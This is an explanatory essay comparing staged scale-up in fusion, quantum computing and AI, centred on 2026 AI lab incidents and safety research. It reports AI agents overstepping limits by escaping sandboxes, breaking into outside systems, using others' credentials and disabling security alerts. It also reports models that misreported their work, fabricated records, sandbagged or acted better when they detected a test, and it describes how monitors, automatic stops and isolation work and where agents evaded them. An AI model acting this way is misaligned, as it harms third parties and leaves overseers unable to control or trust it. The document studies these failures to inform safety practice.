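Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, while one at the Critical level also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Only the Critical level can therefore trigger a pause in training. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, basing it on risk reports and safety roadmaps and dropping its earlier pledge to pause when safeguards fall short.

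The 2025 framework also lists research categories, which OpenAI considered worth studying but not ready for thresholds. They include long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards. The events of 2026 involved both, so the framework had no threshold for the most serious behaviour OpenAI encountered that year.

### The halts after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents left the test environment during an evaluation meant to reveal their cybersecurity skills safely, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the models were running without their usual guardrails because OpenAI had meant to keep them in a sandbox, an isolated software environment.

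OpenAI learned of the break-in only a week after it happened, according to Fortune (2026). The models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. The company did monitor its models, but mainly in internal deployments and frontier RL runs, which it considered the riskiest. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that this monitoring did not cover all training and inference with tools. (Inference means running a trained model to produce output.)

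The company first stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, then examined the remaining jobs one by one. It also halted RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. During the halt, engineers strengthened the research environments, red-teamed them (attacked them to look for weaknesses), and extended the monitoring.

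In the new monitoring, simple classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated reviewers. If the reviewers find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the inference computation it covers.

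OpenAI tested the system by replaying the recorded activity from July. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that an alert came about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. That is much faster than a week's delay, but the engineers already knew what this incident looked like, so the replay does not show how well the system would detect an unfamiliar one.

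OpenAI announced the two-week halt on 18 August with a list of completed and continuing repairs. It did not specify a test result that the new controls had to achieve before training could resume. Outsiders could see that the company had done a great deal of work but could not judge whether it was enough.

Anthropic also had to stop some of its work. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during wrongly configured evaluations. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), the company halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments (the tasks and software in which a model trains) for several weeks. Training in the lower-risk environments could continue, so this was narrower than stopping RL on a whole group of models.

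### Astra and the largest training run

OpenAI's second reason for slowing down came from a capability evaluation. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. It based this on several days of internal tests and on expert assessments. Astra had played no part in the July incident.

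Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. Of all the stops in 2026, this came closest to a planned pause point during development. OpenAI had written down the threshold and the consequence in April 2025, and it acted before it was certain that Astra had crossed the threshold. By September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold.

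The framework was vaguer about when development could speed up again, requiring only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. In August OpenAI turned this into practical conditions by requiring its strictest security for work involving Astra and monitoring every use of the model with tools. On 18 August many training and evaluation jobs were still waiting to move to environments that met the new standard. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that researchers would have to wait as long as the move took.

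OpenAI held back its largest planned RL run for longer. In the meantime, it used smaller training runs and evaluations to study model behaviour, check the safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment, which means that a model acts as its developers intend and responds to human oversight. It restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, but continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs.

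The stated reason for the restart concerns the safeguards around the run more than the model. Better isolation and monitoring limit the harm that a badly behaved model can do, but researchers can only partly predict from small runs whether a larger one will produce such a model.

OpenAI published one measurement of behaviour when it launched Astra as GPT-6 Astra in September. Its engineers had built a test, based on the July incident, that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. The true rate may be above zero, and how far above depends on the number of trials. After 100 trials without a failure, it could still be as high as about 3%. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test.

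### The September halt

On 20 September a research model reached the internet during a training exercise that was supposed to be offline. It had trouble finding some obscure information and eventually queried an outside chatbot. The new monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. This was better evidence about detection than the replay because it was unrehearsed.

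Stopping the model took much longer. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, the automatic stop failed to trigger, and staff shut the run down by hand two and a half hours after the alert. If the alert had the highest priority, the rule OpenAI published in August would have required them to pause the run after 30 minutes.

OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models. It would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and doing further red-teaming. This time outsiders knew from the start what kind of evidence would end the pause, though not what result would count as a pass.

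For the red-teaming, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. After July, the company had reduced the connections that a model might use to reach the internet, but had kept some for logging, performance data and authentication. Business Standard reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost all of these services that gave them limited internet access. They also found ways to communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated from.

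OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced Model Training After Security Overhaul* reports that the company resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. It now trains those models without live internet access. In support of the restart, OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That finding does not rule out a more difficult route that a more capable agent could find.

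OpenAI had restarted its largest run under the new requirements in August, only about three weeks before the September incident. If almost every remaining connection still had a weakness, the tests behind the restart were probably too limited. The September campaign was more demanding because agents actively searched for ways out.

Some reports give the wrong date for this incident. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* dates it to 2 September, which would make the halt 29 days long. OpenAI says the halt lasted 11 days, which fits a date of 20 September.

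### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September OpenAI also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. In a *Wall Street Journal* interview quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the new model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always tell users truthfully what it had or had not done. She said it was also more prone to press ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

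The September halt did not cover GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI tested the model's behaviour before release, found it worse than before, and held the model back. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business. OpenAI hopes to train the same base model with more reinforcement learning and use it for later versions, so no restart date was needed.

Scheduling tests by compute growth might not have prompted this one. OpenAI cancelled the release less than a month after GPT-6 Astra came out, and at 15-fold growth a year, effective compute rises by only about 25% in a month, far short of a twofold or fourfold interval. Reinforcement learning can apparently worsen a model's behaviour without making the model much larger, so developers need to repeat behavioural tests for every new version.

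The predecessor's perfect score on the test built from the July incident also did not mean that it stayed within bounds in general. Jain's comparison does not identify the individual tests it used, so the two results may measure somewhat different things. Even so, a developer who relied on the older model's score would have missed the decline.

### Safety cases for training

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers should also be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, including during training.

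The writer of a safety case has to state each claim that must be true for the system to be safe and give evidence for it, whereas a list of test results leaves readers to work out what the results prove. Reviewers of a safety case can look for the weakest claim, and after an incident engineers can identify which claim was false.

The September incident illustrates this. In its safety case for the exercise, OpenAI assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong, but the second held. A safe run also requires stopping the model in time, which neither assumption covered. A reviewer who asked what happens after detection might have found the faulty automatic stop beforehand.

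Reviewers also have to check whether the safeguards can fail together. If isolation, detection and stopping each fail one time in ten, independently, all three fail together one time in 1,000. If a shared weakness means that detection and stopping always fail together, the figure rises to one in 100. Shared weaknesses are a realistic concern. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found a weakness in OpenAI's internal system that could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. An automatic stop that depended on the monitors would not have been triggered by those actions.

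On 28 September, during the halt, the company proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as an aspiration and expresses doubt that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of AI capability. A safety argument based on today's model may therefore miss unexpected behaviour that emerges with scale in the next one.

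The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* sets out much of the technical content:

- Developers should check training tasks for flawed rewards, so that they do not teach a model to cheat.
- They should red-team the sandboxes with checkpoints from the training run itself, which makes the attackers about as capable as the model they have to contain.
- Automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, because a model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning might learn to hide its intentions.
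- Developers should measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels at which this blocks further progress.
- Monitors should be able to pause a run automatically, and nobody should be able to alter the records of what agents did.

The blocking levels come closest to a proper pause point because they connect a measurement to a decision. According to thezvi, the guidelines also call for written dissents, a way to return to an earlier version of the model, and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The guidelines cover only RL, so a company needs separate arguments for internal use and public release.

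Mowshowitz considers the proposal a large improvement on current practice but doubts that even full compliance would make a sufficient case for very advanced systems. He would like an attempt to break the rules to count as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it. This makes statistical sense because, if one attempt in 100 succeeds, a developer who counts only the successes discards 99% of the evidence and will probably notice a worsening trend much later.

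OpenAI put part of the proposal into effect in November with a system called Control Room. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must now be linked to an approved safety case. Before the model can produce output, the software checks that the job still has permission to run. If Control Room fails, the software refuses all requests for output from these jobs.

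The model stops producing output within 35 seconds of an order to stop the job. Control Room cuts off the output centrally, which should prevent a repeat of an automatic stop failing inside one particular job. The central cutoff does not speed up the decision to stop, which may have caused some of September's delay.

### The November rule and outside checks

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into three stages. Researchers first train and test it in sandboxes, then employees use it for practical work, and finally the public gets access. The model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of the model's alignment. Alignment matters more as the model gains access to real systems.

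These stages are based on access rather than growth, which was the basis for stages in the 2023 policies. A model could become much larger while staying in the research stage, so the safety cases for RL runs have to govern that growth. The rule does turn two important transitions into planned pause points. OpenAI had no such pause points for most of what went wrong in 2026.

| OpenAI's stop in 2026 | Had OpenAI set the trigger in advance? | What it needed before going ahead |
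|---|---|---|
| Two-week halt of RL after the July incident | No | Safer environments and wider monitoring, with no published pass mark |
| Astra slowdown from 7 August | Yes, the Critical threshold | Safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk |
| Largest RL run, held until 28 August | Partly, since the run was for future versions of Astra | New safety and security requirements, with evidence from smaller runs |
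| 11-day halt from 20 September | No | Confirmation that the gap was closed, and further red-teaming |
| GPT-6.1 Astra release | Apparently, through tests before release | A better-behaved model after more RL |

Both general halts in RL training were therefore unplanned, as were Anthropic's pauses. In these cases the companies discovered that a safeguard they relied on did not work, which they could not have learned from any threshold for model capability. The Astra slowdown and the shelved release resulted from tests that OpenAI ran deliberately.

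OpenAI itself made the decisions to resume. Its internal Safety Advisory Group may review such decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. According to Axios, the company voluntarily told the US administration about the Astra delay, but this does not mean it needed the administration's approval.

METR and Redwood came closest to an independent check. They found several weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in 2026 and published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after training had resumed. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. OpenAI's wider review of its agents' activity since July has led it to notify more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity, and those organisations can at least check what happened on their own systems.

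Other assessors arrived too late for the decisions of August and October. OpenAI said on 9 October that it was still finalising their contracts (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*), and it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The assessors can receive checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring records, depending on what each assessment needs. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they get less than the employee-level access Altman promised in September.

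For Apollo's external assessment, six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their safeguards, that demanding tests do not provoke them to do so, that they have not tried to during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, because finding no attempts would be much weaker evidence that a model had never tried if it could plan one without detectable reasoning.

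Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but cannot request a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removals affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Four months after the agreement's signing would be mid-March 2027, and OpenAI may have made several more decisions about whether to continue training by then.

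## Where the comparison between fusion, quantum computing and AI holds and where it fails

The argument for using staged scale-up in AI as physicists and engineers use it has four premises:

1. Some dangers appear only when a system grows.
2. Developers can take steps small enough to meet a new danger in a mild form.
3. Instruments can detect the danger at that stage.
4. Developers can then stop and repair the system before enlarging it further.

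A programme that meets all four conditions will find its worst problems while they are still cheap to fix. AI fits this argument less well than fusion or quantum computing, mainly because it can be scaled up in more ways and a model can detect when it is being tested.

### Dangers that appear only with scale

Fusion supports this premise most clearly. No tokamak has yet held a plasma that gets most of its heat from fusion, and ITER may be unable to avoid beams of runaway electrons that operators of present machines usually have to create on purpose. In quantum computing, Google could see its hourly error bursts only in codes that rarely failed for other reasons. But a faulty quantum processor only gives wrong answers and wastes money, so quantum computing is better evidence that scaling brings surprises than that it brings dangers.

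In AI, a model's size is a poor guide to what it can do. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) points out that the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 easily outperforms the 180-billion-parameter Falcon. Larger models produce more toxic text and leak more memorised data, but both problems already occur in models far smaller than those regulators single out.

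This objection counts more against using parameter count to measure danger than against the premise. A developer who makes a model more able with better data or more reinforcement learning (RL) has also scaled it up in the sense that matters for safety. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares four pairs of models. In each pair, developers made the second model by giving the first more reasoning training, mostly through RL. Averaged across the pairs, the second model exploited loopholes more often on all but one of the evaluations, including in environments unlike its training. The models within a pair share the same base, so extra parameters are an unlikely cause. The first models also exploited some loopholes, so the danger was already present and grew with training.

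### The axes along which AI grows

A tokamak has a few size parameters. The formula behind ITER uses eight quantities, all of which its engineers can choose or estimate before the first plasma. A quantum processor grows mainly in its number of qubits, its code distance, the number of linked chips and the length of the calculation. An AI system can grow along at least five axes, and counting training computation doesn't measure most of them.

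| What grows | How a new problem can appear | Does a count of training computation register the growth? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The model gains abilities that smaller models lacked | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | The model learns to exploit flawed rewards | Only slightly, while RL is a small share of the total |
| Computation at use | The same model solves harder problems by reasoning for longer | No |
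| Tools and access | The model can act on outside systems | No |
| Number of interacting agents | Agents share what they find and combine their actions | No |

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) says that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% as much computation as pretraining. With pretraining held fixed, a company that starts with RL at that level could increase it a hundredfold while raising total training computation by only 98%. If tests are required each time the total doubles, that increase would fall just short of requiring a new one. If they are required only each time the total quadruples, RL could grow about 300-fold between tests.

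The 2023 policies of OpenAI and Anthropic used effective compute, which should rise when a training method improves. But to convert an improvement from RL into an equivalent amount of pretraining, a developer usually has to measure the model's capabilities, and the schedule was meant to determine when to do that. This gap in the schedule has narrowed as RL has become a large part of frontier training. Once RL uses as much computation as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total 5.5-fold, which is enough to trigger testing under either policy.

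An AI model can use more computation per problem after its training has ended. OpenAI's charts for o1, its first reasoning model, show accuracy on a mathematics contest rising from roughly 20% to 80% as the model used about a hundred times more computation per problem, with no change to its training. A safety test that gives the model little time to reason can therefore miss abilities that a user who allows it more computation will find.

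Heim and Koessler also cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can match a 5- to 20-fold increase in training computation, or about one to two fourfold steps, without a new pretraining run. Running many agents together adds another kind of growth, as OpenAI found when a group of agents broke into Hugging Face.

### What compute thresholds can do

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report models above 10²⁶. Hooker objects that no government has justified these thresholds, that they leave out the computation used to run a model after training, and that they rely on predicting which skills appear at which scale, which researchers cannot do. She proposes a threshold that moves with each year's models and a risk index that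 combines several measures.

Heim and Koessler defend thresholds on training computation for a narrower purpose, as a first filter for deciding which models regulators should examine. A company can estimate the computation before training begins, and outsiders such as cloud providers can check it, whereas a model's abilities can't be tested until the model exists. Heim and Koessler want regulators to choose safeguards based on the results of the examination.

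The advice to count only pretraining has held up less well. It was based partly on the fact that fine-tuning took little compute and partly on the lack of scaling laws for anything other than pretraining. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) argues that reasoning models weaken the link between pretraining and ability on which the thresholds depend. The AI Act refers to the cumulative computation used for training, and Caputo doubts that this wording covers the new source of ability unless regulators interpret it very broadly.

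The filter is still useful to a regulator with few staff, but it is inadequate for a developer deciding when to stop and test, because a model can change a great deal without crossing the next threshold. The developer needs a trigger for each axis. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since two settings on each of five axes give 32 combinations. ITER's operators handle a smaller version of this problem by raising the current and the share of tritium separately. An AI company can similarly test a model without tools, then with tools, then in a group, although problems that need several changes at once will appear only at the end.

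### Theory behind the extrapolation

Whether a step in scale is small depends on what engineers already understand. Physicists know the equations that govern charged particles in a tokamak well, though they cannot fully solve them for a turbulent plasma. The equations show them which ratios a small plasma must share with a large one and which they have to extrapolate. Similarly, Google's engineers could tell that their error-correcting codes fell short because they could compare their measurements with a theoretical ideal.

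AI developers fit a curve to the losses of small models, but they have no accepted equations from which to derive the curve's constants or predict the point at which a model will start to deceive its users. They also have no list of ratios that, if matched, would make a small model behave like a large one.

This contrast has limits. ITER's size also rests on fitted exponents, the turbulence models of the 1990s disagreed widely about its fusion power, and OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss accurately from a fit alone. Theory helped fusion physicists most by showing them what to distrust. The turbulence models drew attention to the temperature at the plasma's edge, which the standard formula leaves out. AI developers have no similar guide to the behaviour that a smooth loss curve leaves out.

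### Meeting a danger in mild form

JET's loss of vertical control at modest current was a small version of the event its engineers feared at full current. The team at TFTR lost several days of work to a disruption at 9.3 megawatts, and its effects stayed inside the machine. A burst of errors on a quantum chip spoils a calculation, but the team can run it again.

An AI failure can spread further than a failure in a fusion device or quantum processor. An agent may reach systems that belong to other people, and if someone steals a model's parameters, the developer cannot recall the copies. The harm depends heavily on what the agent can reach, so even a small increase in ability could cause serious damage the first time the agent uses it.

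Mild forms do occur, however. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes audits in which OpenAI gives AI agents a lot of computation to search for faults in its models. The audits found models that had used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that blocked their progress, tried to leave an isolated environment to recover lost data, and fabricated records without telling the user. In an earlier internal case, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent thought this included monitoring notifications and switched off security alerts. OpenAI learned from this ordinary misunderstanding about a kind of mistake that could do great harm in a more powerful system.

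AI developers also have an advantage over tokamak operators, because they can restore a saved model, while operators cannot undo damage such as a melted wall. Developers can keep early failures mild by isolating the model, much as a vacuum vessel contains a plasma. But isolating a model is harder, because a model can search for weaknesses in its containment and a plasma cannot. OpenAI's own red-teaming agents found weaknesses in almost all of the connections that the company had kept open. Small steps therefore give AI developers little protection unless the isolation is good enough for the more capable model at the next stage.

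### Models that recognise a test

A language model may detect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and act differently as a result. Measurement can also disturb a physical system, as when reading a qubit changes its state, but that disturbance does not depend on what the experimenter hopes to learn. A tokamak plasma, for example, behaves the same way whether physicists are trying to set a record or calibrate an instrument.

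Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well models can do this when asked. They gave 12 models a collection of 746 records of chats and agents' work, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. The score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In all three families of closed models, the newest did best:

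| Developer | Oldest model tested | Newest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| OpenAI | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Google | 0.76 | 0.87 |

Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. The limit holds only if the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. The real conversations also came from public collections, which may differ from a company's traffic.

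Evidence about whether models recognize tests unprompted comes from the reasoning they write before they answer. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that, during part of o3's reinforcement learning, the share of samples in which the model mentioned that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) adds that this happened before any safety training and without any alignment tasks in the training mix. On capability tests the rate stayed at zero.

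Metagaming, a broader habit in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it, increased on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning did not explain the increase, because metagaming also rose in a task where the length of the reasoning hardly changed. The most likely explanation is that thinking about the grader helps a model earn rewards. If so, more RL can make a model more capable while making its test results less trustworthy. Fusion has only a weak parallel, in that neutrons interfere with the cameras.

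The trend since then has been uneven. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to near the American level within months. But *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) found no more metagaming in GPT-5.5 than in a late checkpoint from o3's training. According to the trade outlet Forkast, Apollo found that a GPT-5.5 checkpoint voiced awareness of being tested in 43% of samples, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only 16%.

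A fall is hard to interpret because a model may notice a test without writing that down. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 states that the model is often aware of being tested or graded and does not always say so. It also reports that awareness of the grader increased during training and is lower in deployment.

Situational awareness matters for safety only if it changes what a model does. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a researcher gave Anthropic's models a task with a tempting shortcut, then added one line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of taking the shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also exploited a flaw in a programming task that was not designed as a trap. The researcher calls the work very tentative, and the comparison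 covers only one environment, but the change is too large for chance alone to explain.

The effect can also make a model look worse than it is. On 3 November 2026, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI published a comparison of six models in a test of whether they respect warnings and in roughly similar real programming sessions. Infobae reports these results:

| Measurement | In the test | In real use |
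|---|---|---|
| Share of runs in which the model mentioned being evaluated | 57.0 to 83.7% | 4.6 to 23.5% |
| Success in respecting warnings | Lower for all six models | 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points higher |

A model's belief about the test's purpose seems to have mattered most. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their input, presumably because they took the genuine warnings for an attack. The two groups of runs may have differed in other ways, and the tests only approximately matched real sessions. Even so, a developer cannot correct for a model's awareness of being tested by assuming that every model behaves worse outside the test.

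### Realistic tests and measurements inside the model

One response is to make tests hard to distinguish from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They used the frequency of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies as a forecast, then compared it with the frequency after release. In these tests, the new model showed signs of recognising a test about as often as in real use, and much less often than in traditional evaluations.

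For misbehaviour that became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the method predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 comparable cases. Predictions based on prompts that OpenAI had chosen for their difficulty were right in 7 of 13. The forecast rates were usually within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, a form of reward exploitation. The team forecast it in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies and found it in 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of that error probably came from differences between the simulated and real tools. The team estimates that with a perfect simulation, its largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

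This method is much better than a set of obvious tests, but it is built for typical use. Williams and colleagues could expect to detect a new misbehaviour only if it occurred in at least about 3 of every 100,000 replies. Conversations with an older model also contain few requests that only the new model could fulfil. Long tasks with many tools are harder to imitate, and OpenAI warns, according to Infobae, that a single inconsistent response from a simulated tool can reveal the simulation. Newer models may also detect simulations that earlier models did not.

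The other response is to look inside the model. Li and colleagues cite work in which a simple classifier detected evaluation awareness from a model's internal activity, and other work in which weakening the internal signal changed the model's behaviour. Anthropic used this second method on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which by the end of its training mentioned being tested in about 80% of cases. Its rate of misbehaviour on the company's existing tests had dropped to zero. When researchers suppressed the signal, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

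Later results are less clear. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that the same treatment modestly increased that model's cooperation with misuse and had limited effects elsewhere. Anthropic suggests that the model may behave worse in real use than in tests, or that it may recognise misuse partly by checking whether a request is a test, in which case the treatment removed a useful skill. A plasma physicist who switches off one heating beam has a much better idea of what else has changed.

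Outside testers usually cannot use these methods on closed models. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that they need access to a model's internals because evaluation awareness increasingly affects tests that look only at answers. Developers should combine the remedies for this problem, which together make the instruments usable. The instruments still do not measure behaviour as dependably as a neutron count measures fusion.

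### Stopping, repairing and the time between steps

AI is the easiest of the three systems to stop. OpenAI's Control Room can cut off a job within 35 seconds, and a paused model does not decay. Fusion operators can also end a pulse quickly, but they cannot change a machine's size after building it. Quantum engineers can correct a fault in the next chip, usually within a year or two.

Proving that a repair has worked is much harder in AI. JET's engineers could measure the forces as easily after strengthening the vessel's supports as before, but training a model on its past misbehaviour may teach it either to behave well or to hide what it is thinking. In one of OpenAI's tests, which tempts a model to falsify a log, o3 did so in 95.2% of samples before its later training and in 0.7% afterwards. Metagaming, or thinking about the grader, fell from 54.9% to 2.7% in its written reasoning. Schoen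 and Nitishinskaya cannot yet tell whether the model had acquired better motives or had stopped writing such thoughts down. In another test, where a high score would block the model's deployment, deliberate underperformance increased from 1.7% to 10.8% over the same period.

Repairs also take time, and AI developers have little of it between steps. TFTR's operators had almost eleven years to learn about their machine before they added tritium. On the capabilities index of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, or about once every seven weeks.

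AI's steps can be large even when each new leader beats the old one by only a little. The count of lead changes includes several companies overtaking one another, and one company's own models can differ by much more than the gap between rivals. An index of average ability can also rise slightly while one dangerous skill improves sharply. Even a small step only helps if someone finishes studying it before the next one. Apollo's assessment inside OpenAI will take four months, long enough at that pace for the leader to change twice.

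AI researchers can run thousands of tests in parallel in a day, while a large tokamak produces a few dozen pulses, so seven weeks may be plenty for questions that an automated test can answer. People still have to do the slower work of searching for unfamiliar kinds of behaviour, interpreting a model's internal activity and checking repairs independently. The rapid pace probably makes the industry's steps smaller on average, but leaves too little time to learn from them about the behaviour that matters most.

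The table rates how well each field supports each premise.

| Premise | Fusion | Quantum computing | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some dangers appear only with scale | Strong: self-heating and the largest runaway beams need a large machine | Strong for rare errors, though these threaten results and budgets more than people | Moderate: danger grows with ability, which only partly follows size |
| Small steps meet them in mild form | Strong within one machine, moderate between generations | Moderate: repetition codes expose rare errors early but may understate the damage | Weak to moderate: developers must stage several axes and keep failures isolated |
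| Instruments detect them in time | Strong where operators have installed the right ones | Moderate: some errors still have no known cause | Strong for unstable training, weak to moderate for behaviour |
| Developers can stop and repair | Moderate: operators can change how a machine runs but not its size | Strong: the next chip can include the repair | Strong for stopping, weak for proving that a repair worked |

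## How commercial pressure weakens staging, and the case for skipping stages

Every stage costs money and delays the machine people want. Suppose a company plans a $5 billion power plant and could first spend $1 billion and three years on a smaller one. If each year of delay costs $300 million, the extra stage costs $1.9 billion. That expense is worthwhile only if there is at least a 38% chance that the plant would otherwise fail completely, for a reason the smaller machine would have revealed. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that a careful builder can sensibly skip a stage.

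### The case for fewer stages

Engineers may learn little about the final machine by building an intermediate one. TFTR's best plasmas, the supershots, were of little use to ITER's designers. In quantum computing, a logical qubit with one error per million cycles requires 1,457 physical qubits of the quality Google had in 2024. A machine with a few hundred of those physical qubits is too small for even one such logical qubit, and building it gives engineers no practice in cooling and connecting thousands of chips.

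A long series of stages can also preserve an outdated design. ITER's designers had settled its size and magnetic field by about 2000, but D-T operation does not start until 2039. Engineers have since learned to build much stronger magnets from high-temperature superconductors, but ITER's builders could not adopt them without starting again. IBM's processors are cheaper and quicker to make than ITER, so IBM could change its error-correcting code partway through its roadmap.

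Companies in a hurry also run into some problems earlier. Scientific American's *Helion Energy wants to build fusion power on a start-up timeline* describes how Helion, a fusion company in Washington State, had to replace research-grade switches with solid-state ones that can survive hundreds of millions of pulses. A laboratory machine that fires occasionally would not have needed them. Troy Carter, who directs fusion research at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, worked on a 2021 government report that set a target of 2040 for the first US pilot plant, but he now thinks one is feasible in the 2030s.

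### PsiQuantum's large machine

PsiQuantum makes qubits from particles of light, which it routes through silicon chips. The company believes that commercially valuable quantum computing requires error correction, and therefore a very large machine. Its chief executive, Jeremy O'Brien, says in TechRadar that "only building the real thing" will deliver the benefits, by which he means fault-tolerant machines with around a million qubits. The company stresses the difficulty of manufacturing the chips, cooling thousands of them and networking the modules reliably, which a small computer would hardly test. Ordinary semiconductor factories can make the chips, so PsiQuantum expects to gain more from preparing for mass production than from building a series of small computers.

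The company still tests its components and subsystems in stages, but leaves out the smaller complete computers that its competitors build. PsiQuantum's *Breaking ground on Australia's quantum future* lists a British site for testing prototype cooling cabinets and a Californian one for assembling its "largest intermediate scale test systems yet". PsiQuantum also says its latest $1 billion funding round will pay for large prototypes to check the architecture and how the parts work together.

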